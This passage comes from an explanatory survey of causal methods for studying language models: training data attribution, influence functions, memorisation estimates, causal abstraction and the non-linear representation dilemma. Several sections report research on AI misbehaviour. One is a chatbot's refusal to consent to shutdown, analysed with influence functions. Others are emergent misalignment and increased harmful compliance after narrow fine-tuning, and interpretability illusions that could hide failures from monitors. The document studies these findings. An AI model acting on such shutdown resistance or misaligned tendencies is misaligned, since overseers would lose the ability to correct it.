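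Even the exact effects of single documents can be misleading. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of documents, in which a network succeeds if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For instance, groups 1 and 2 might both explain that storms close airports, and groups 3 and 4 that airport closures lead to cancelled flights. Each group has an effect of zero when removed alone, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the network fail.

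### Adjusting for confounders in existing data

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how word counts in the training text affect the predictions of 32 models, including several versions of BERT. They wanted to know whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often alongside his name, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

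The researchers drew a causal graph by hand of how facts, sentences, word counts and predictions affect one another, and applied the same kind of correction as for the storm town's weather records. For each name, they compared the word that most often appears in the same sentence with the second most frequent one, adjusting for how often each pair occurs. Some prompts stated a different relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that ignored the wording would still answer "France".

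BERT-base was 18.5 percentage points more likely to answer with a word if that word was the one that appeared most often with the name in the training text. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, and was within half a point of zero in networks with random weights. Having the exact sentence in the training text made a difference of only about 3 points. In a version of RoBERTa, a related model, appearing often with the name had a smaller effect (5.8 points) and appearing often with the phrase had a larger one (16.6 points).

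These estimates assume that the researchers observed every confounder, which may not be true. For example, Enrico Fermi's name might appear in more sentences with Rome than with any other city because he was Italian, but a network could also predict Rome because his name sounds Italian, regardless of how often the two names appear together.

Retraining is a more direct test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The model trained with these sentences got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, or about 660. The model trained without them got 261 of these wrong, but its overall score was only 3.2 percentage points lower because it got about 160 other facts right that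 the first model had missed. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, could make the model less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

Sentences that mention both halves of a fact therefore seem to matter, but models still learned about 60% of the known facts without them. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can also infer a fact from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the gains and losses could be training noise.

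### Memorisation without retraining

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates a narrower effect, which is how much training on a passage improves the network's prediction of that same passage. It uses difference-in-differences, a method from economics, and needs only one training run, with copies of the network saved along the way.

Suppose that just before the network trains on a batch, the average log-probability is −100 for the passages in the batch and −102 for passages it never trains on. Later, the averages are −90 and −96. The batch has improved by 10 and the other passages by 6, so the estimate of memorisation is 4. Comparing only the later scores would give 6, which wrongly includes the initial gap of 2.

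The method assumes that the network's performance on both groups of passages would have improved equally if it had trained on neither, and that a batch has no effect before the network trains on it. The first assumption is plausible if passages are assigned to batches at random. The method estimates an average effect over passages, not the effect of any single passage. But the estimate is for one network, whereas an average over seeds describes the range of networks a training procedure can produce.

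Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation of many batches was undetectable, and it was strongest for the most recent ones. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference, perhaps because they measured memorisation differently. Lesci and colleagues did not retrain the models without the passages, so the accuracy of their estimates depends on the two assumptions.

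This method separates memorisation from generalisation. What the network learns from a batch about text in general also improves its predictions of the other passages, so the subtraction removes that improvement. To find out which documents cause the general improvement, researchers need a method that measures effects on other text.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a document affects any chosen output. They do this by calculating how the trained weights would shift if the document counted slightly less in training, and extrapolating to its complete removal. The estimated change in an output f after removing one of N documents, z, is

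(1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the weights and L(z, θ) is the loss on the document. The symbol ∇ gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each weight, and the matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the current weights.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and its loss on each of ten numbers is half the squared distance between the number and the weight. The best weight is then the mean of the numbers. If the mean is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, removing that number lowers the mean to 4. The influence function estimates the new mean as 5 − 9/10 = 4.1.

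The formula works here because there is one best solution and training has reached it. Language models usually meet neither condition. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates as how the trained network would respond if the document counted slightly more in the training loss, with a penalty for changing the network's weights and its other outputs. They expect these estimates to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

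"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) estimated how adding a passage to the training data would change a model's outputs, for models with up to 52 billion weights. One test text was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this text but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and one about a man struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that larger models generalise from more abstract similarities. The influence was also spread over many passages, which makes it unlikely that the models were copying from a few.

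However, a passage had a significant influence only if the part related to the prompt came before the part related to the answer. For a prompt about a storm, "The storm closed the airport" should therefore have much more influence than "The airport closed because of the storm".

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) checked several methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 400 different selections from a dataset and comparing the results with each method's predictions. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 would mean a method put the outcomes in the right order.

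| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, as used by Grosse and colleagues | The finished network | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished network, with compressed calculations | 0.18 |

The method in *MAGIC* (2025) predicts what would have happened in one particular training run with different training data. It requires a pass forwards and backwards through the whole run for each output of interest, so it suits fine-tuning better than pretraining a large model.

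Noise in the retrained networks can also lower these scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that even a perfect method would have a correlation of only

1 / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of seeds averaged for each selection, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the data. They estimated λ at 0.39 for GPT-2 in a similar experiment. With one seed, a perfect method would then score 0.85, and correcting for the noise would raise a score of 0.26 only to about 0.30. Influence scores can themselves vary between runs that differ only in the order of the data, as *f-INE* (2025) reports.

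A method with a weak overall correlation can still find some important documents. In another experiment, on only ten texts, *LoRIF* removed the 128 passages with the highest estimated influence on each text, out of 232,585. GPT-2's perplexity on that text, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages lowered it by 0.07.

The most influential documents often don't contain the fact or pattern in question. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at facts and grammatical patterns that their models had learned only when the relevant sentences were in the training data. For facts, at most 35% of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest mentioned both halves of the fact. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% of the top ten contained a reflexive in the model trained on the most text, though the share was higher in models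 trained on less. A simple keyword search returned ten top-ranked sentences that all contained a reflexive. But many of the other sentences that influence functions picked out resembled "the boy hurt his knee", which could be indirect evidence for the same rule. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) supports this interpretation. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, it found that removing influential sentences of this kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

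### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a small dataset takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it with different data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chatbot with 7 billion weights on 20 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model then complied with 91% of other harmful requests from the same collection, up from 0.2%. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, the rate was only 0.5%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the increase. A mixture of 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples gave 90%.

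The harmful examples must have made the difference in the mixture, since the harmless ones had almost no effect on their own. Yet influence functions ranked a harmful example first at most 7% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. Choosing the training example with the most similar activations found a harmful one 98% of the time. But that method does not reliably find causes either. In a test with OLMo-3-7B in *LoRIF*, it found examples that looked relevant, but an extra training step on them changed the model's outputs much less than a step on the examples that influence functions had found.

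Models can also learn facts that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this fact to answer other questions, with no examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them and calculate its inverse.

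The unnamed city is a latent variable that the experimenter can change. A model might answer "Paris" simply because Paris is famous, so the important comparison is with a model trained on distances from another city. If the answer changes with the distances, the distances must have caused it. Jin and Rinard avoided this kind of retraining by imagining a world where the instructions swap meanings. The city experiment still depends on pretraining, because a model that knew no geography could not infer Paris from the distances.

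In the most worrying examples, fine-tuning changes behaviour that seems unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

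Misbehaviour of this kind varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers could identify risky questions before they fine-tune a model.

Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment that used their software to find the training examples most responsible for emergent misalignment. Removing those examples before fine-tuning reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as removing the examples flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text.

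Determining which feature of the examples matters is harder. Insecure code differs from ordinary code in its flaws and in what it suggests about the programmer's intentions. Researchers can separate these by keeping the code the same but having the user request it for a computer security class. If the misbehaviour disappears, the flawed code alone cannot be responsible.

### Finding the route through the network

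When researchers choose the fine-tuning data and compare the result with suitable controls, they can have little doubt that the data caused the change in the model's behaviour. Their explanation of how the change works inside the network is usually a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. This is consistent with one shared change affecting the model's responses to both, but the shift could accompany the misbehaviour without causing it.

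Steering offers a stronger test. In the experiment with financial data, the researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original Llama model and used it to steer the misaligned one. The misaligned model's score on a test of honesty had fallen from 56% to 46%, and steering raised it to 75% or 79%, depending on the method. But misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 21% or 24%. The direction clearly affects the behaviour, but a loss of honesty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since about half of the misaligned answers remained after steering had more than restored the honesty score. Steering can also suppress a behaviour that arose in some other way, so the drop in misaligned answers doesn't show that a loss of honesty caused them.

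Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method introduced by Casademunt and colleagues, intervenes during training. The researchers choose a direction v of length 1 that seems to represent an unwanted concept. Throughout fine-tuning, they replace the activations h with

h − (v·h)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. The network has to learn the task without it. After training, they stop removing v and compare the network's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts with that of a network fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

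Suppose ordinary fine-tuning led to 40% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning with the ablation led to 4%, with no loss of skill at the training task. This would show that blocking v changes how the network generalises, but not that v is a mediator, a variable through which the data affect the behaviour. The ablation also alters the updates to other weights, so training could have arrived at a different solution for reasons unrelated to the concept. Repeating the experiment with a random direction, and with one for an unrelated concept, would help to rule this out.

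A further test would remove v from the activations of the network that had ordinary fine-tuning. If the rate stayed at 40%, v would have influenced what the network learned without being needed for the finished behaviour. If the rate fell, the behaviour would depend on v, at least on the tested prompts. Removing v might leave the rate unchanged even if v is a real mediator, because another part of the network could take over, as GPT-2's spare attention heads did in the gift task. Researchers could also transplant the change along v into the original network to see whether it is enough to produce the misbehaviour there.

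## Whether any algorithm can be read into any network

Researchers who remove or transplant a direction assume that networks store variables as directions. This assumption restricts the alignment map between the network and the high-level model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some such restriction, almost any network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, including algorithms the network doesn't use.

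### What the theorem assumes

The alignment maps in the theorem reversibly rewrite a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length, then assign some of those numbers to each variable. To swap a variable, an experimenter rewrites the activations from both runs, replaces the base's numbers for that variable with the source's, and reverses the rewriting. In distributed alignment search, the rewriting is essentially a rotation, so each new number measures the activations along one direction, but the theorem allows any reversible rewriting.

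It makes five assumptions.

1. Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all texts of finite length.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations at that layer lead to that output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one number to spare in every layer.
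5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the most surprising, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies it with probability one if its activations have unlimited precision. Real computers round numbers, so the proof does not strictly apply to transformers run on them. The third assumption can fail in language models that cannot rank some token first, though this seems to be rare.

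### How to make a network match the wrong algorithm

The network that adds x and y and then adds z illustrates the proof. Suppose someone claims that it computes T = y + z and then adds x. To test this, we move T from the source (4, 5, 7) to the base (1, 2, 3). The false algorithm predicts 12 + 1 = 13. Swapping x + y, the sum that the network really computes, would give 9 + 3 = 12. But we can build a map under which the swap makes the network output 13.

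1. Rewrite the activations so that two of the new numbers, a and b, each encode the whole input. The base then has a = 123 and b = 123, and the source has a = 457 and b = 457. This is possible because the layer has lost no information.
2. Let a stand for T. Anyone who reads a = 457 can work out that T is 12.
3. Swap a, so that the base run has a = 457 and b = 123. No input produces this combination in an ordinary run, so the map can translate it into any activations we like. We choose activations from which the remaining layers output 13.

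We then do the same for every other combination. We never run out of activations, because a small enough change to a layer's activations doesn't change the output, so infinitely many activations lead to each output.

The network now passes every test of the false algorithm, but it never adds 5 and 7. We added them ourselves in step 3, and the map is a table of such choices. For 1,000 inputs, the table needs 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. A linear map with 16 directions among 1,000 activations needs only 16,000 numbers, however many inputs there are.

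### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues searched for them by training reversible neural networks to make each swap produce the algorithm's answer.

They tried the gift task on four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. For all four models, the search found maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy while the weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the search could still align the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately than before training.

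This doesn't contradict the fifth assumption, because the accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap. An untrained network gets the task wrong when it runs normally. After a swap, the map sets the activations, and it can set them to values that lead to the right answer.

The researchers then followed the largest model through training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. The accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

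They found a similar pattern in a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects are alike. The most complex map exceeded 80% before training, and simpler maps gradually caught up as the network learned.

Some searches failed. One algorithm for the task with two pairs keeps a copy of the first object and uses it later. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give, with every kind of map. The network still had the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. But many of the activations were so close together that the map probably lacked the capacity to separate them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it reached 99% on those examples.

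In another case, the search found no good map for a version of the largest Pythia model that had learned the gift task. The researchers suspect that they did not tune the search well enough. A low score can therefore result from either a weak search or a wrong algorithm.

### The case for and against linear maps

Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to carry out a known algorithm. The inputs were three pairs of objects, and A, B and C stand for whether each pair matches. One network had to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" and another the equivalent "B and (A or C)". With linear maps at the layer that held the variables, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly.

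So linear maps identified the right algorithm and non-linear maps could not. However, the test favoured linear maps, because training had forced each network to keep its variables in separate groups of neurons. A network trained without that constraint might store them differently.

The network that compares two pairs may be an example. With linear maps, the accuracy for the two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it stayed close to perfect. These accuracies don't show whether the network no longer kept the comparisons separate by that layer and the non-linear map reconstructed them, or whether the network still kept them separate in a form that a linear map cannot read.

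Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but if we allow any map, we learn nothing from a match. Running more interchange interventions cannot settle how networks store information, because the results depend on which maps we allow.

The evidence on whether networks store variables linearly is mixed. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activations along that direction, so a linear map cannot separate the positions. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a linear map can still capture because a circle lies in a plane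 and two directions are enough to pick out a plane. For now, linear maps seem a reasonable first choice for language models, as long as researchers do not treat a failed linear search as proof that a variable is absent.

### Whether a map works on new inputs

A map that works like a table should fail on inputs that are not in the table. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the gift task. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. In a further experiment with the largest Pythia model, the test and training sentences had no names in common. The non-linear map for the untrained model failed, while the one for the trained model was still perfect. The linear map for the trained model also did reasonably well.

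This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict behaviour on unfamiliar text, because testing on unfamiliar text is also what separates real structure from overfitting. The earlier experiment with Alpaca supports this, since directions found in a network with random weights stopped working entirely in the transfer tests.

But it matters how new the inputs are. The maps for the untrained Pythia models worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test sentences would not have shown that they were bad. In the networks with three pairs of objects, the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers, and non-linear maps still made the wrong algorithm fit. Inputs outside the training range would be a harder test, though no one can be sure in advance which kind of change will reveal a bad map.

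The test can also reject a correct description. GPT-2 small follows the three-step algorithm for the gift task on ordinary sentences but not on those that mention both names twice, so a map that failed on the second kind of sentence could still be right about the first. A failure to generalise therefore shows that a description has limits, but not that it was wrong for the original inputs.

### The price of complexity

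Another way to rule out tables is to prefer simple maps. Researchers who trained probes faced the same problem a few years earlier, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed several remedies:

- check how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and correct for it;
- report accuracy together with the probe's complexity;
- measure how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors;
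- use probes that learn without labels.

Researchers have not agreed on a solution. Suppose a linear map fits one algorithm with an accuracy of 0.90, and a two-layer map fits another with an accuracy of 0.97. Whether the second algorithm is the better description depends on how much accuracy an extra layer must add to justify its use, and no theory specifies that amount.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is more informative. An eight-layer map fits the largest Pythia model perfectly both before and after training, so its score is not evidence of what the model learned. Linear maps do much better after training, so at least part of their score must reflect something the model learned. But Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task, so the map may also be supplying some of the answer. They lean towards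 thinking that the Pythia model stores this variable linearly, but say they cannot justify this formally.

### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. Philosophers have argued about similar results for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected to theories on which a physical system carries out a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the program's, because such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also affect one another as the program's parts do. The new theorem strengthens Putnam and Searle's objection because it holds even with that requirement.

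They accept it because such a map gives an experimenter complete control in principle. To make the addition network behave as if T were 12, we look up the right activations and insert them. We can also change one variable without disturbing the others. If explaining a system means knowing how to change its behaviour, they consider the map a complete explanation.

However, they distinguish between a system carrying out an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the system's behaviour. An explanation should also predict new behaviour, which it can do only if its variables take a form native to how the system works.

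The addition example supports the distinction. A researcher can use the false map to control the network on every input in the table, but it gives no information about any other input. The control is also of little use, because whoever builds the table must already know the answers. However, Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard these maps are to find. They write that reversible neural networks could not learn them, but Sutter and colleagues succeeded in most of their searches.

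Their answer also leaves the main question open, because there is no general definition of a form native to a network. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another. Until someone can state that restriction independently, a map's success on new inputs is the best evidence that it meets the restriction.

### More than one description of the same network

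Simple maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of it. Finding a good match therefore does not rule out a different algorithm or location.

A subspace can also match for the wrong reason. In what Aleksandar Makelov and others call an interpretability illusion, changing a subspace alters the behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, although the network normally carries the variable of interest along another route.

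A made-up network shows how this could happen. It has to report whether a switch is on, and its activations include three numbers.

- r is 1 if the switch is on and −1 if it is off.
- d has the same values as r, but no later layer uses it.
- e is 0 for every input.

The network answers yes if r + 2e is above zero. In ordinary runs, the answer therefore comes from r alone.

Suppose a researcher searches only combinations of d and e and tries the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). The base has the switch off, so (d, e) = (−1, 0), and the source has it on, so (d, e) = (1, 0). Swapping the part along this direction changes the base to (0, 1). Then r + 2e = −1 + 2 = 1, and the network outputs yes, as predicted. The reverse swap also works, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, although the network never uses this direction in ordinary runs. The researcher could expose the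 problem by swapping d alone or e alone, which would change nothing.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causation. In the example, the direction does change the answer, so a developer could use it to control the network, but it gives a wrong account of how the network normally gets its answer.

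The normal route is the one that matters for predicting failures. If r took the wrong value on an unfamiliar input while d was still right, the network would answer wrongly, but a researcher monitoring the direction between d and e would see nothing unusual.

### Testing the measures on systems with known structure

Nobody knows the true high-level model of a large language model, so researchers can't use large language models to check whether interchange intervention accuracy is a good measure. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated systems whose correct description is known. They range from a gas of particles to a microprocessor, and one is a transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training. For each system, the researchers wrote a correct high-level model, an alignment map and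 several broken versions. They then compared more than thirty measures.

Measures that compare only outputs or statistics often failed to distinguish the correct descriptions from the broken ones. Measures based on interventions did best, but interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only the final output, missed four of the six faults the researchers planted in small test cases.

The proposed measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six faults. It samples interventions at random and averages the difference between what the high-level model predicts and what the system does. It also adds random noise to the parts that the map leaves out, since these should have no effect if the description is complete. For example, if a description of a thermostat left out the manual override, it would pass every test in which nobody touched the override. Versions of the measure without the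 noise missed two of the six faults.

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken description reliably. Descriptions that are rarely wrong take more. For example, one false description of the transformer that ranks the numbers in a list is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. With ten numbers, this happens one time in ten, and detecting the error with 95% reliability takes about 25 interventions. By the same rule, a description that fails on one input in 1,000 would take about 2,500. Sampling would never expose a fault on a kind of input that the tester never draws, such as prices above 10 dollars in the price-range task.

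The new measure does not resolve the dilemma, because it evaluates a map that someone has already chosen, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The noise test makes passing harder, because in the map for the false addition algorithm, b contains a hidden copy of the input, which noise in b would destroy.

But the noise test would also be difficult to use on a trained language model. Even if a researcher has correctly found where the language model stores the position of the giver's name, adding noise to all the other activations would ruin the answer, because they carry the information about which names the sentence contains. To pass the test, the high-level model would have to include everything else in the prompt that affects the answer.

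### Declaring the answers instead of the algorithm

Distributed alignment search requires a complete algorithm but uses only the answers that the algorithm gives after each swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, from November 2026, therefore requires only a list of the answers that a variable can produce and a rule for which answer should follow a swap. The expected answers come from the network's own probabilities.

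For example, the base question asks what colour coconuts are, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, so the answer is C. In the source question, the fourth option is correct. If a subspace carries the position of the chosen option, replacing its value in the base question with its value from the source question should make the network answer A. The researcher has to write down only the four labels and the rule that the source's position replaces the base's. The method then looks for a subspace that produces this result, using only linear maps because of the theorem.

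With the same amount of data and training, the new method located variables about as well as distributed alignment search and was better at following the network's mistakes. The researchers compared it with a subspace trained on the correct answers, using Gemma-2-2B and school science questions. In the 111 test pairs where the network had answered the source question wrongly, the network repeated that wrong answer after the swap in 85.9% of pairs with the new method and 72.1% with the other subspace. Predicting errors requires a description of what the network does, and training on correct answers partly describes the task instead.

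The researchers also trained a small controller that edits the subspace without a source prompt. It produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions. When the variable was whether an addition carries a one, it succeeded only 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

The weaker requirement also limits what the method can establish. It can show where a network carries the position of the chosen option, but not how the network selects that option. Its inventors concede that the subspace might not be unique and might act through an unrelated pathway.

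The subspace also transferred only partly to questions with different labels. The researchers found it using questions with letters as labels, then used it unchanged on questions with digits. The swap moved the answer to the source's position in 92–96% of cases when only the source question had digits, but in only 45–49% when only the base question did, even though the network answered 95% of questions with digits correctly without a swap. With digits, the network still stores the position in the subspace but must also get its answer in some other way. Subspaces found by distributed alignment search behaved the same way.

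## What can be claimed when the causal variables are not given in advance

Every method for finding a variable in a network requires someone to choose which variable to look for. In the storm town this was easy, because the storm, the headline and the flight report are separate things that someone could change one at a time. A network comes only with activations, so a researcher who calls some combination of them "honesty" or "refusal" may have named something that nobody can change in a single, well-defined way.

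### A variable with two parts

Medicine has the same problem. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine a study of total cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which helps prevent it. In their example, a medium total can mean high LDL and low HDL, with an 80% risk of heart disease, or low LDL and high HDL, with a 10% risk.

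In their made-up population, 48% of people have heart disease, and so do 61% of those with medium total cholesterol. A doctor can't use either figure to predict what would happen if a drug set a patient's total to medium. The risk could become 80% or 10%, depending on which kind of cholesterol the drug changes. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single figure and would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

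If the risk depended only on the total, every such drug would have the same effect, and total cholesterol would be a good variable for studying heart disease. It could still be a bad variable for studying a disease that depends on HDL alone. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong credits the philosopher James Woodward and others with the rule that we should study the effect of X on Y only if interventions on X are well defined with respect to Y.

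A steering vector for honesty could, like total cholesterol, combine variables that have different effects. It might make a chatbot more willing both to admit ignorance and to contradict the user. If the test questions all come from users who are mistaken, both changes raise the honesty score. But being more willing to contradict users does harm when they are right, and another vector with the same score might not cause that harm.

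There may be no uniquely correct set of variables. Suppose b is the sum of a and an independent quantity d. The system has an arrow from a to b if we describe it using a and b, but no arrow if we describe it using a and d, and both descriptions fit the same data. They differ on what counts as changing a single variable, since setting b to 5 while leaving a alone changes d by an amount that depends on a. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends an earlier result of this kind to all linear causal models, and asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues for justifying the choice by the measurements and modelling techniques available. That helps less with a neural network, because researchers can record and set every activation.

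### What counts as changing a variable

A defender of the total cholesterol model could object that a drug that raises only LDL is not a proper intervention on total cholesterol. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with this kind of reply in a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar sets B to 5, but A changes. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well, and has him try again until the result matches her prediction. By this standard, every causal model that fits the original observations passes every experiment, because only experiments that agree with the model count.

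This circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it follows from four rules that each sound reasonable:

- if an action has exactly the effects the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention;
- no action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects;
- whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering;
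- an action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

One solution is to drop the first rule and accept only interventions that set a variable independently of its usual causes. An experiment can then refute the cholesterol model. In the example, one unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2 and one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Across the population, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an increase of 0.5 in the score, so the model predicts that raising the total by one unit will raise the score by 0.5. But adding one unit of LDL, which raises the total by one unit, raises the score by 2. Under the circular reading, a defender of the model could have said that the action also changed how heart disease depends on cholesterol. With enough possible actions, however, the restriction can also rule out sensible models.

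Jørgensen and colleagues point out that developers can try to make a language model more honest through several kinds of training, and that people share no intuition that would settle whether these are the same intervention. Distributed alignment search can lead to Sofia's mistake too, because it picks the directions for which swaps give the predicted answers. A researcher who responded to every failure on new inputs by searching for new directions would make that mistake.

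### A claim about refusal on three rungs

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the alternatives their evidence cannot distinguish. The main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

A claim on the first rung is that the activations in some layer predict refusal. They might predict it without influencing it, if an earlier layer represents something else, such as violent words, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

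At the second rung, the researcher tests whether overwriting the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses. Even if it does on the tested prompts, edits elsewhere in the model might work just as well, so the researcher may not have found *the* refusal mechanism.

The third-rung question is what change to the activations would have made the chatbot refuse one particular prompt that tricked it into complying. The answer for this prompt may not hold for others.

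Joshi and colleagues regard third-rung claims as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same sampling noise and change one activation. Their view does fit questions such as whether the chatbot would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. No single activation is labelled "recognised as harmful", so the answer depends on the alignment map.

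They also reviewed 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers, comparing the rung each method supported with the rung the wording implied. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method had established. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of scored claims and two for 12.4%. Gaps were equally common inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space does not explain them.

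This figure measures wording, and it depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. Joshi and colleagues counted "encodes" as a third-rung claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a classifier can extract the information. They also scored hedged claims as if they were unhedged. When they excluded gaps that came only from conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47%. Language models did the scoring, with some human checking, and agreed only moderately on which rung a claim belonged to. So the wording of about half of the claims suggests more than the evidence supports, but the review doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

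### Switching components on and off

Two hypothetical chatbots each have two components, A and B, for detecting harmful requests. One chatbot refuses if either component is active, and the other refuses only if both are. Normally, harmful requests activate both components and harmless requests activate neither.

| Experiment | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on A alone for a harmless request | Refuses | Complies |
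| Switch off A alone for a harmful request | Refuses | Complies |

A is sufficient but not necessary for refusal in the first chatbot, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. A researcher who only switches components on will miss A in the second chatbot, and one who only switches them off will miss it in the first. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse earlier advice to do both. Even then, success with A in the first chatbot does not show that A is the only mechanism, because B would have passed the same test.

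An average can hide differences between prompts. If switching off A stops 30% of refusals, A may be necessary for those refusals and irrelevant to the rest. Anyone who claims that A is necessary should therefore specify for which prompts.

### Causes that hide one another

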